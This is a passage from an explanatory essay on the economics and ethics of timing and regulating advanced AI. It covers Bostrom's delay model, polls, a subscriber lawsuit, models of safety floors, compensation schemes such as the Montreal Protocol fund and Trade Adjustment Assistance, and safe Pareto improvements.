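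Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the best delay from 8.8 years to 15.3, because the centuries after a successful launch count for much less. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the best delay from 8.5 years to 5.7, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life. Risk aversion generally favours waiting, and Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death.

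In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Developers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. Before any test, the average risk is 50 per cent. Ignoring the safety work done in the meantime, one pass lowers that estimate to about 20 per cent and one failure raises it to about 80. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming earlier after passes and later after failures. Better tests could help old people, who have little time left, by shortening the wait after a pass, and young people, who have a lot to lose, by delaying the launch after a failure. They help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

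Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A short pause then would also harm the old and ill less than a long one now.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. This affects the best date for society if we accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the earlier example with a 50 per cent risk, the person with 8 years left gained 6 years from launching, and the person with 60 years left lost 20. The net loss of 14 years counts against launching. If we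 counted each of the first person's years four times, the gain would be worth 24 years and would outweigh the loss.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait than people in rich countries because their average remaining life expectancy is lower, even though they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the difference in age structure only partly offsets this gap.

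The prioritarian argument also depends on how we decide who is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting years of life.

| Who counts as badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| People with few years remaining | The old and ill | Earlier |
| People who have lived few years so far | The young | Later, though other reasons for priority may outweigh this |
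| People with a short total lifespan | Older people in rich countries, on Bostrom's forecast; unclear in poor countries | Earlier in rich countries |
| People who may die before about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting only the years someone has already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. The example is persuasive, but it gives both patients the same total lifespan. People who want to favour the young may be thinking of those who will die young, and total lifespan captures that concern better than current age does.

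Comparing people by total lifespan requires a forecast of life expectancy. An 80-year-old with 8 years left will live to 88, while a 25-year-old with 60 years left will live to 85, so the younger person is slightly worse off. Bostrom reaches the opposite result for rich countries because he assumes that life expectancy will keep rising, which benefits the young most. On that assumption, people now aged about 80 have the shortest total lives.

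On the full cup view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. This view makes superintelligence less valuable, because much of its promised benefit is very long lives. It also makes an early launch worse for the young, who might lose years they would otherwise have had, while people over 70 have little at stake. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

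The study supports Bostrom's claim that old people value their lives, but it also counts against his argument that they have the most to gain. If someone would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health, a year in excellent health is worth at most about 9 per cent more to them than a year in their current health. That is far less than the doubling in quality that Bostrom uses in several of his calculations, although restored youth and great wealth might be worth more than good health at 80.

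### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Most critics' first objection was that Bostrom's model gives no weight to the people who would never be born if everyone died. One online critic asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, even this modest concern for the future lengthens the delay from about 9 years to 22, and halves the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent.

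Bostrom answered that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out. His earlier papers had emphasised future generations instead. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about all possible future people. His critics agreed, but replied that people can care less about future generations and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

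A related objection is that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, but he expects the two to roughly cancel out. That answer doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue, or who want to live in a world they understand.

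Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. This would prevent a few executives from risking everyone's lives, but it would not settle the conflict between old and young, because a majority with decades left to live could still vote for a delay that most 80-year-olds would not survive.

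Another critic pointed out that the simple model cannot distinguish a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies from the certain killing of 97 per cent of people, chosen by lottery, so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases. Bostrom replied that the model only shows when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable. He added that the lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes and that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but none makes the gamble on extinction look better. Anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the lottery is certain to leave survivors.

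The model also assumes that everyone who survives the launch receives the benefits. Suppose success leads to a treatment that adds 20 years of life, but only one person in four gets it. For someone with 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33 to 11 per cent. The poor may be the least likely to get the treatment, so they could have the weakest reason to want an early launch. Bostrom says his paper does not cover which countries or people would benefit most. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI, which some critics fear.

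Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom recognises that effective anti-ageing treatment would make a long delay much less harmful. If age-related decline were about to slow by 90 per cent, people could wait 50 years at less risk of death than they now face in ten. Critics wanted him to estimate the probability of such a breakthrough and include it in the main calculation. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow. Slow progress may justify a low estimate, but the probability still matters because people who expect to live much longer anyway lose less by waiting.

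Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself room to deny it. Bostrom does write that his analysis alone supports no particular policy, and he discusses ways a pause could go wrong, which affect who loses from it. If the leading developer pauses alone, it gives up part of its lead, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could push the work into military projects or other countries. An international ban could become permanent, and then the young would lose the benefits too.

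### What people want

According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 79 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, more than in any other age group. People in households earning under $50,000 a year were also more worried about losing jobs to AI than those with higher incomes (56 per cent compared with 47 per cent). These results don't match the interests that Bostrom assigns to people, which would make the old and the poor the most eager for AI to advance. His model leaves out jobs, so it misses a reason why poorer workers might benefit from a slowdown.

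The age gap is smaller on other questions. In a June 2026 survey, the Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over and 55 per cent of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure for under-30s was 31 per cent in 2021.

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they don't necessarily want to stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults thought the pace was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules.

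None of these figures measures support for a pause by age or income, and respondents weren't asked to weigh a risk of extinction against a longer life, so the figures are only weak evidence against Bostrom's account of people's interests. He also warns that people's preferences can differ from their interests, because they may disagree about the risks or care about their grandchildren. But the polls make it hard to argue for speed on the ground that the old and the poor want it.

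### The subscribers' lawsuit

In September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots over a proposed slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors and would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paid subscribers across the United States.

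Each subscriber's loss would probably be small. If the slowdown delays by six months an improvement worth $5 a month to each subscriber, each loses $30, and ten million subscribers lose $300 million. People who can switch to a developer outside the alleged agreement would lose less. Few people would sue over $30, but in a class action lawyers can represent the whole group in return for a share of any award, which is one way around Olson's problem of getting large groups to act. The $300 million figure does not include what the same subscribers would gain from safer AI.

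The plaintiffs' baseline is the progress that competition would have produced. They object to the cost of falling short of it, and also to rivals privately agreeing to do so. They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, even though this could reduce the value of a subscription just as much. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer even argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between companies control its safety.

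Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow government waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting work. The waiver looked hard to get because President Trump had rejected calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley had ruled out supporting an antitrust exemption for the companies.

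## Testing whether a rule benefits everyone, and compensating those who lose

The chatbot subscribers who sued over the proposed slowdown did not object to companies asking the government for rules. Companies sometimes have a selfish reason to ask, because each may be willing to spend more on safety only if its business partners do the same, and a promise between them may be too easy to break. A rule that looks like a cost to all of them can then leave them all better off.

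### How a rule can benefit the companies it binds

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this situation as a game between two companies. A developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. First, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

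In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Let *g* be the level the developer provides and *s* the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally, and we set the price and cost parameters to 1, their utilities are

developer: *s*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. The specialist moves last, and it stops when another unit of safety would cost more than the half unit of revenue it brings in. It therefore adds 1/4, whatever the developer did. The developer can predict this, and the same calculation leads it to provide 1/4 too. Final safety is 1/2, and each company earns 1/4 − 1/16, or 3/16.

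Now suppose the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 1/2 and the specialist to reach 1. Each company adds 1/2 at a cost of 1/4 and receives half of a revenue of 1, which leaves it with 1/4. The rule doubles the final level of safety and raises each company's utility by a third.

Without the rule, the companies spent too little because each paid the full cost of its own improvements but received only half of the extra revenue. An informal agreement would not fix the underspending. If the developer provided the agreed 1/2, the specialist would earn more by adding 1/4 than by adding the 1/2 it had promised. The specialist would then earn 5/16 and the developer only 1/8, less than the 3/16 the developer would earn with no agreement. The developer would expect this, so it would not make the larger investment.

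Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation. Companies can also have less admirable reasons, such as wanting a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A contract with penalties could also solve the problem, but only if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it.

### When a rule is too weak or in the wrong place

We can use the same equations to work out what other floors would do, keeping the equal split of revenue.

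| Floor | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's utility | Specialist's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |

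A floor for the developer alone raises safety but leaves the developer worse off. A floor of 1 for the specialist alone produces as much safety as the rule that binds both companies, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out, and the specialist earns nothing.

The last rule makes the product less safe than no rule. Without a floor, final safety would fall to 0.25 if the developer did nothing, because the specialist would add only its usual 1/4. With the floor, the specialist has to bring safety up to 0.49 by itself, so the developer can stop spending on safety and lose hardly any revenue. In the paper's version of this example, the companies also renegotiate the split. The developer ends up with almost 88 per cent of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49.

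Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fixed split that gives both companies something. The floor has to be below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway, so a modest, uncontroversial standard for medical chatbots could make the chatbots slightly more dangerous. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety. Safety fell when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. The rules that helped both companies were roughly as strict for one as for the other.

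Whether both companies gain also depends on how they share the revenue. If the developer takes 60 per cent, the specialist earns 0.16 without a rule and 0.15 with floors of 0.5 and 1, so the rule is no longer a Pareto improvement. Lowering the final floor from 1 to 0.9 makes both companies better off. The specialist then earns 0.20, and the developer's utility rises from 0.21 to 0.29. Anyone who claims that a rule benefits everyone should test it against several plausible splits.

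### Providers, competitors and customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that sells its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Such accidents cost the agencies money, so they will pay more for a safer model. The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with each firm over its fee.

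The provider may spend too little on safety because the firms keep part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $3 million and save each of ten firms $500,000. If the provider can recover only 40 per cent of the savings through higher fees, it receives $2 million and won't do the training, even though the eleven companies together would make a net gain of $2 million.

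A rule requiring the training would leave the provider $1 million worse off and the firms $3 million better off. But if the provider earned only $800,000 from this market, it would leave, and the firms would lose the model. A subsidy could prevent this. If each firm paid $150,000 towards a $1.5 million subsidy for the training, the provider would gain $500,000 and each firm would gain $150,000. Tsoy suggests a similar arrangement, in which a regulator subsidises the provider and recovers some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. He also finds that a very strict standard for the firms' own products can make them give up the model, because they must pay for the extra safety work.

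In Tsoy's model, a floor never reduces spending on safety. He attributes the difference from the earlier result to his more detailed treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The models also differ in how a customer responds when its supplier cuts back on safety. The specialist in the first game adds the same amount of safety however little the supplier provides. Tsoy's firms have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a floor below that target changes nothing. Neither model uses data from real companies. A study of what companies do when an AI provider cuts its safety work would help regulators decide which model to trust.

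A rule that helps every company in these models might not help everyone. Laufer and colleagues calculate utilities only for the developer and its specialists. Tsoy's main welfare measure includes what consumers gain from the firms' products, but he counts the harm that accidents do to consumers only in an extension. Neither model includes users whom the safer product refuses to help, or start-ups that cannot afford to meet the standard.

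Both models also assume that companies lose money when their products are unsafe. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives its users bad advice, but less plausible for a model that helps someone create a pathogen, because most of the victims would be strangers to the company. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. If customers paid nothing for protection against such a risk, a safety floor would only cost the companies money. A test of whether a rule benefits everyone therefore has to include every affected party.

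### Calculating compensation

If that test shows that some people are worse off, we can ask how much compensation would return them to the baseline. For example, the biologist whose net gain from an AI subscription fell from $100 to $40 a year would need $60 a year. Compensation can also be in kind, such as when a developer gives vetted biologists access to an unfiltered model.

Compensation becomes harder when people lose different amounts. Suppose a filter costs 10,000 biologists an average of $270 each, or $2.7 million, and is worth $4 million to everyone else. The filter passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. But half of the biologists lose $100 and the other half $440, and the developer can't tell which are which. If it pays each biologist $270, half of them are $170 short. If it asks them how much they lost, they all have a reason to answer $440, and paying that to all of them would cost $4.4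 million, more than the filter is worth to everyone else.

Checking the claims might help. If each check costs $100, the bill is $2.7 million in compensation plus $1 million for checks, which the winners could afford. But if the government raises the money through a tax that costs the economy another 20 cents for every dollar collected, the bill rises from $3.7 million to $4.44 million, and the winners would be better off without the filter. A measure can therefore pass the Kaldor-Hicks test even when nobody could afford to compensate all of its losers in practice.

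Some people who lose from a rule do not claim compensation, for the same reasons that they do not complain. Others know what they have lost but cannot prove it. For instance, the family of a patient who dies during a delay cannot show that faster AI progress would have produced a cure in time.

Money can also be a poor replacement for what people have lost. The Hamilton Project (2023) reports that workers who lose a long-held job typically earn 15 to 25 per cent less for the rest of their working lives, or about $220,000 in total. A large enough payment could replace those earnings, but Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, cites research that finds a particular harm in having and then losing a job, an income or a position in the community. No later payment can compensate someone who dies.

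### Who should pay

The people who gain from a safety measure are the obvious ones to fund compensation for those who lose. If the measure helps millions of people by a few dollars each, only a government can realistically collect from them. Charging the gainers directly is easier when a few people gain a lot, but they may not have the money when the losers need it.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) examines this problem for AI as a whole. It divides workers into those whom AI can replace, those who help to build it, and those in neither group, such as doctors and teachers, whom AI makes more productive. As AI improves, the wages of replaceable workers fall, the wages of AI's builders grow faster than the economy, and other wages grow in line with the economy. Growth is large enough that all three groups can be better off than before AI if the government taxes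 the builders and gives the money to the workers they displace.

How high the tax should be depends on the baseline. To keep replaceable workers' consumption at its pre-AI level, the tax rate first rises and then falls, because the economy eventually grows enough that a lower rate can maintain that level. If every group is to gain in the same proportion, the rate has to keep rising, because AI keeps widening the wage gap.

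Dario Amodei has said that sharing the gains will involve taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies, and OpenAI has called for higher taxes on capital. Jackson and Kanik's results suggest that taxing company profits may not be enough at first. If a single company controls AI, its profits are initially smaller than the losses of the workers it displaces, and only later become large enough to cover them. Until then, the government also has to tax the people who build AI. Jackson and Kanik's model probably underestimates the cost of compensation, because it assumes that people work just as much when their wages are taxed.

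Safety measures can create the same timing problem. A pause causes losses straight away, while much of its benefit may come years later, so a promise to compensate the losers out of future gains may not help them when they need it.

### What people who create risks owe to others

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) starts with the people who bear the risk. It gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she will share the danger whether or not she agrees to the project, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. In contrast, someone who asks for compensation because a safety rule has cost them money usually assumes that they were entitled to impose the risk.

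They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, in proportion to their expected harm. This is especially important when full compensation afterwards would be impossible, for instance because the victims would be dead or the company responsible bankrupt.

Suppose a developer exposes each of a million people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10 per person, so the developer owes $10 million. A filter that halves the risk would reduce this debt by $5 million. If the filter costs $2 million, a developer that had to pay for the risk would install it voluntarily. Without the principle, we might have treated the developer as a loser and tried to compensate it for the $2 million.

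A payment in advance makes up for the risk only on average. About ten people in this example will lose $1 million, and $10 does little to make up for that unless they can use it to buy insurance. Insurance would not help with a risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

Bostrom and colleagues also warn that the principle could discourage useful risks. Suppose the project is worth $5 million to the developer and $20 million to other people. After subtracting the $10 million in expected harm, it is worth $15 million to society. But if the developer had to pay for the harm and could not charge for the benefit to others, it would lose $5 million, so it would abandon the project. Making companies pay for the harm they do to others without rewarding them for the good can give them worse incentives than doing neither.

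Bostrom and colleagues want everyone alive when superintelligence is developed, and anyone else it could harm, to receive a share of the benefits. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5 per cent of its output would guarantee everyone $40,000 a year. But people would receive the money only if the project succeeded and they lived long enough, and promising it to them doesn't show that they agreed to the risk. The paper leaves concrete policies to later work, so it doesn't settle who would enforce the promise.

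### The Montreal Protocol's fund

Governments have tried actual compensation on a large scale to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts ozone-damaging chemicals, many of them once common in refrigerators and foam. When a developing country gives up such a chemical, the whole world benefits slightly, but the country's own factories have to pay for new equipment. Richer countries therefore pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers these costs.

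According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the fund had disbursed $3.90 billion. It has approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. Since 1991, those countries have phased out 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. The fund has paid out less than $8,000 for each weighted tonne. Several of the worst groups of chemicals, including CFCs, have been phased out entirely in these countries. These are the fund's own figures, and they do not show how much countries would have done without the money, but few compensation schemes have such a clear record of paying losers and achieving their goal.

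The fund's rules address several of the problems with compensation. In December 2024, its executive committee agreed how to pay for a reduction in HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate (Multilateral Fund, 2025). The fund pays only the additional cost of giving up the chemicals. For manufacturers that use HFCs, this can include equipment, patents, and higher running costs for a limited time. For factories that produce them, it can include lost profits and compensation for workers who lose their jobs.

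Limits on the funding for each project make it harder for companies to exaggerate their costs. A refrigerator manufacturer can normally receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it uses in a year, so a factory that uses 20 tonnes a year would normally get at most about $275,000. Cut-off dates prevent companies from building factories just to be paid for converting them. In many countries, capacity added after 1 January 2020 does not qualify. Governments with plans to reduce HFCs must also report on their previous work when they request the next instalment of funding.

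An agreement that paid countries or companies to limit AI development would need a similar cut-off date. Otherwise, they could build extra data centres to be paid for closing them. Negotiators would also need to settle the details quickly. The treaty's members gave the committee two years to write the HFC rules, but it discussed them from 2017 to 2024 and still left some questions open.

Compliance remains hard to check. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that developing countries are ahead of schedule in reducing HCFCs, an older group of chemicals, but that reported production exceeded reported consumption every year from 2014 to 2024. The total gap was 19,976 weighted tonnes, about one and a half times the latest annual consumption. Exports or stockpiles might explain some of it, but so might unreported use.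 According to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*, the fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects on atmospheric monitoring, which can reveal emissions that countries do not report.

### American help for workers who lost jobs to trade

The United States has a much more disputed record on compensation. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to compensate some of those who lost from freer trade, which Kaldor had left to politicians. According to the economist Richardson, the programme aimed to ease workers' transition, compensate them, and reduce political pressure for protection from imports. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay workers up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year, and longer if they retrained.

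Leibenluft recounts that the government received 26 applications to the program in a little over six years and approved none. Workers had to prove that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the commission that judged their claims interpreted this requirement strictly. The first approvals came in November 1969.

Congress relaxed the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to less than 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration became stricter. Far fewer people applied afterwards, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed. Congress expanded it again in 2009 and let it lapse in 2022. Leibenluft concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help.

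Researchers also disagree about how much the program helped those it did reach. *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012), an evaluation for the Department of Labor, compared participants with similar manufacturing workers who were not eligible. It estimated a loss to society of $53,802 per participant over about four years. Participants themselves lost $26,837, even with the benefits they received, mainly because they earned less than the comparison group. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because many participants spent a long time in training and returned to work during a severe recession, while workers in the comparison group were more likely to have found jobs before it began. When the evaluation compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, the participants' estimated loss fell to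 $9,565.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* reports better results from a study of 300,000 workers. Each group of workers got a government investigator almost at random, and some investigators approved more applications than others. This makes it easier to separate the programme's effect from other differences between the workers. Those whose applications were approved earned $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end of the period.

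The second study's method and longer follow-up make it stronger evidence about the programme's effect on earnings. But even $50,000 is less than a quarter of the $220,000 that The Hamilton Project estimates a long-serving worker typically loses. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups and periods, but it suggests many participants remained far below their baseline.

Dolfin and Schochet add that the programme may have helped make free trade politically possible, and that even a modest contribution would make its total benefits exceed its costs. That might justify the spending to the country as a whole, but most of those gains would go to people outside the programme. By Dolfin and Schochet's own estimate, the participants would still be worse off for having taken part.

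Part of the difference between the two schemes is that the Multilateral Fund usually deals with governments and factories whose chemical use it can estimate, while the American programme had to decide why individual workers had lost their jobs. Compensation for an AI filter could work more like the fund, because the developer has records of what the filter blocked. Compensation for a delay would be more like the American programme, because hardly anyone could prove what they would have gained without the delay.

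Leibenluft thinks help for workers displaced by AI should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly, and let people make their own choices. He particularly warns against complicated approval processes. A developer could follow this advice by automatically crediting customers when a later review finds that its filter blocked a harmless request. The credit would not compensate a biologist for a lost month of research, but she wouldn't have to apply for it.

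### Sharing AI's benefits in return for safety commitments

Countries without leading AI companies have little reason to accept strict safety rules if most of the profits will go elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer them something in return. A treaty could give its members access to AI technology and computing resources, or a place in an international research laboratory. Sharing might also appeal to leading countries that want to sell their products more widely. Under some proposals, certified members would also penalize countries that stayed outside by restricting trade in AI products with them.

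That penalty makes it harder to tell whether a treaty benefits everyone. Suppose a country's income from AI-related business is $100 billion a year. If it signs, it loses $10 billion to the safety rules and gains $8 billion from shared technology, leaving $98 billion. If it refuses, trade restrictions reduce its income to $90 billion. Signing leaves it with $8 billion more than refusing, but $2 billion less than having no treaty. Its signature therefore doesn't show that the treaty is a Pareto improvement, which would require the added safety to be worth at least $2 billion to it. Carrying out the threat would also hurt people on both sides, which is one reason to study safe Pareto improvements, changes to how parties bargain that leave each at least as well off as before.

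Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that the benefits of AI will reach the countries that most need them. Poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products. The United Nations has called for space exploration to benefit everyone, yet most countries have gained little from it. Governments treat the most advanced AI systems as a matter of national security, private companies control most of them, and many countries lack the infrastructure to use them. The United States and China might also use offers of AI to win allies, which would make the recipients more dependent.

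Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore want research on other countries' bargaining power. India, for example, is a large and growing market for American AI companies, so it might be able to demand access to advanced models and help developing its own.

What members receive under a treaty also affects how well its safety rules can be enforced. If they receive computing time or online access to a model, the provider can stop the service when a member breaks the agreement, much as the Multilateral Fund can withhold its next instalment. Members that receive a copy of the model can keep using it after they leave the treaty. They might prefer a copy because they could also keep using it if the provider broke the agreement.

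## Designing bargains that leave every party better off

If a country refuses an AI treaty and the members respond by restricting trade, both sides may end up poorer than if they had settled. But each side will accept a settlement only if it looks better than holding out, and each may expect the other to give way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the problem with Asymmetric Chicken, a game in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

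| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Player 1 might be confident that player 2 will swerve, and so expect 6. Player 2 might be just as confident that player 1 will swerve, and so expect 5. A settlement would have to be worth at least 11 in total to match both expectations, but no outcome is worth more than 7. If both act on their confidence, they crash and get −9 each. A player with doubts also has a reason to hide them, because admitting them would weaken its bargaining position.

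A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this disagreement. The players change the game so that, whatever result they would have reached in the original game, they now reach one that is at least as good for both, so they can agree to the change even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

### Definition and assumptions

A game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. An action is strictly dominated if the player has another action that gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Two games are isomorphic if we can match up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a rescaled version of their payoffs in the other. Rescaling turns a payoff of *v* into *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive and each player has a single *m* and *b* for all their payoffs. This changes the numbers, as converting Celsius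 to Fahrenheit does, but the player still prefers the same outcomes and the same gambles.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A new game is an SPI on the original if every player is certain to do at least as well in it as they would have done in the original. To prove this without estimating how likely each outcome is, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that players never choose strictly dominated actions, and that removing those actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that once the dominated actions are gone, players treat isomorphic games alike, so the actions they choose in one game match those they would choose in the other.

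In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. Raising an army always gives a country a better outcome, so the first assumption rules out the unarmed actions. If both demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each country. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both refrain, each gets 1.

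Now suppose the countries forbid their representatives to raise armies, and reward them as if two unarmed demands were as bad as war. The representatives face a game isomorphic to the armed one, so by the second assumption they play it the same way. Where they would have gone to war, they both make unarmed demands, which are really worth 1 to each country. Every other outcome has the same payoffs as before.

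The first assumption can fail because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer accept, representatives might sensibly choose a dominated action if they can make further commitments or will meet again. The second fails if the labels on the actions affect people's choices. For example, a representative who would hesitate to send an army might readily demand the desert when no army is involved.

The scheme also requires each country to trust that the other's representative is following the altered instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes an alternative that needs no representatives. In a token game, the players each write an action on a piece of paper and reveal the papers at the same time. A binding agreement then determines what they must do in the real dispute. A court can enforce the agreement by checking what the players did, without knowing what they wanted.

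### Asymmetric Chicken, cell by cell

Asymmetric Chicken has no dominated actions, so only the second assumption matters. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a token game that improves on this game if the players can also pay each other. The last column of the table shows one way to produce the new payoffs, which are averages where chance is involved.

| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
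|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 | Crash with 88% probability; otherwise 1 dares and 2 swerves. Player 2 pays 1.2 |
| Dare, swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 1 dares and 2 swerves |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 1 dares and 2 swerves. Player 1 pays 4 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | 1 dares and 2 swerves with 60% probability; otherwise both swerve. Player 1 pays 1.2 |

Each of player 1's new payoffs is 0.8*v* + 1.2, where *v* is the old payoff. For example, −9 becomes −7.2 + 1.2, or −6. Player 2's payoffs stay the same. The new game is therefore isomorphic to the old one, and no result is worse for either player.

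Player 2 cannot gain because of the second row. Its payoffs of 6 and 1 add up to 7, the most the players can share, so neither can rise unless the other falls, and both have to stay as they are. Player 2's other payoffs are −9, which is below 1, and 3 and 5, which are above it. Any rescaling that keeps 1 fixed moves the others either closer to it or further away. Moving them a tenth closer improves −9 to −8 but lowers 5 to 4.6. Moving them further away makes −9 worse, so the only safe choice is to leave all of player 2's payoffs unchanged.

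Player 1's payoff in that row is 6, the best it can get, so moving its other payoffs towards 6 raises them. The third row limits how far they can move. Player 2 must keep its 5 there, which leaves at most 2 for player 1, and the factor of 0.8 raises player 1's payoff from 1 to exactly 2.

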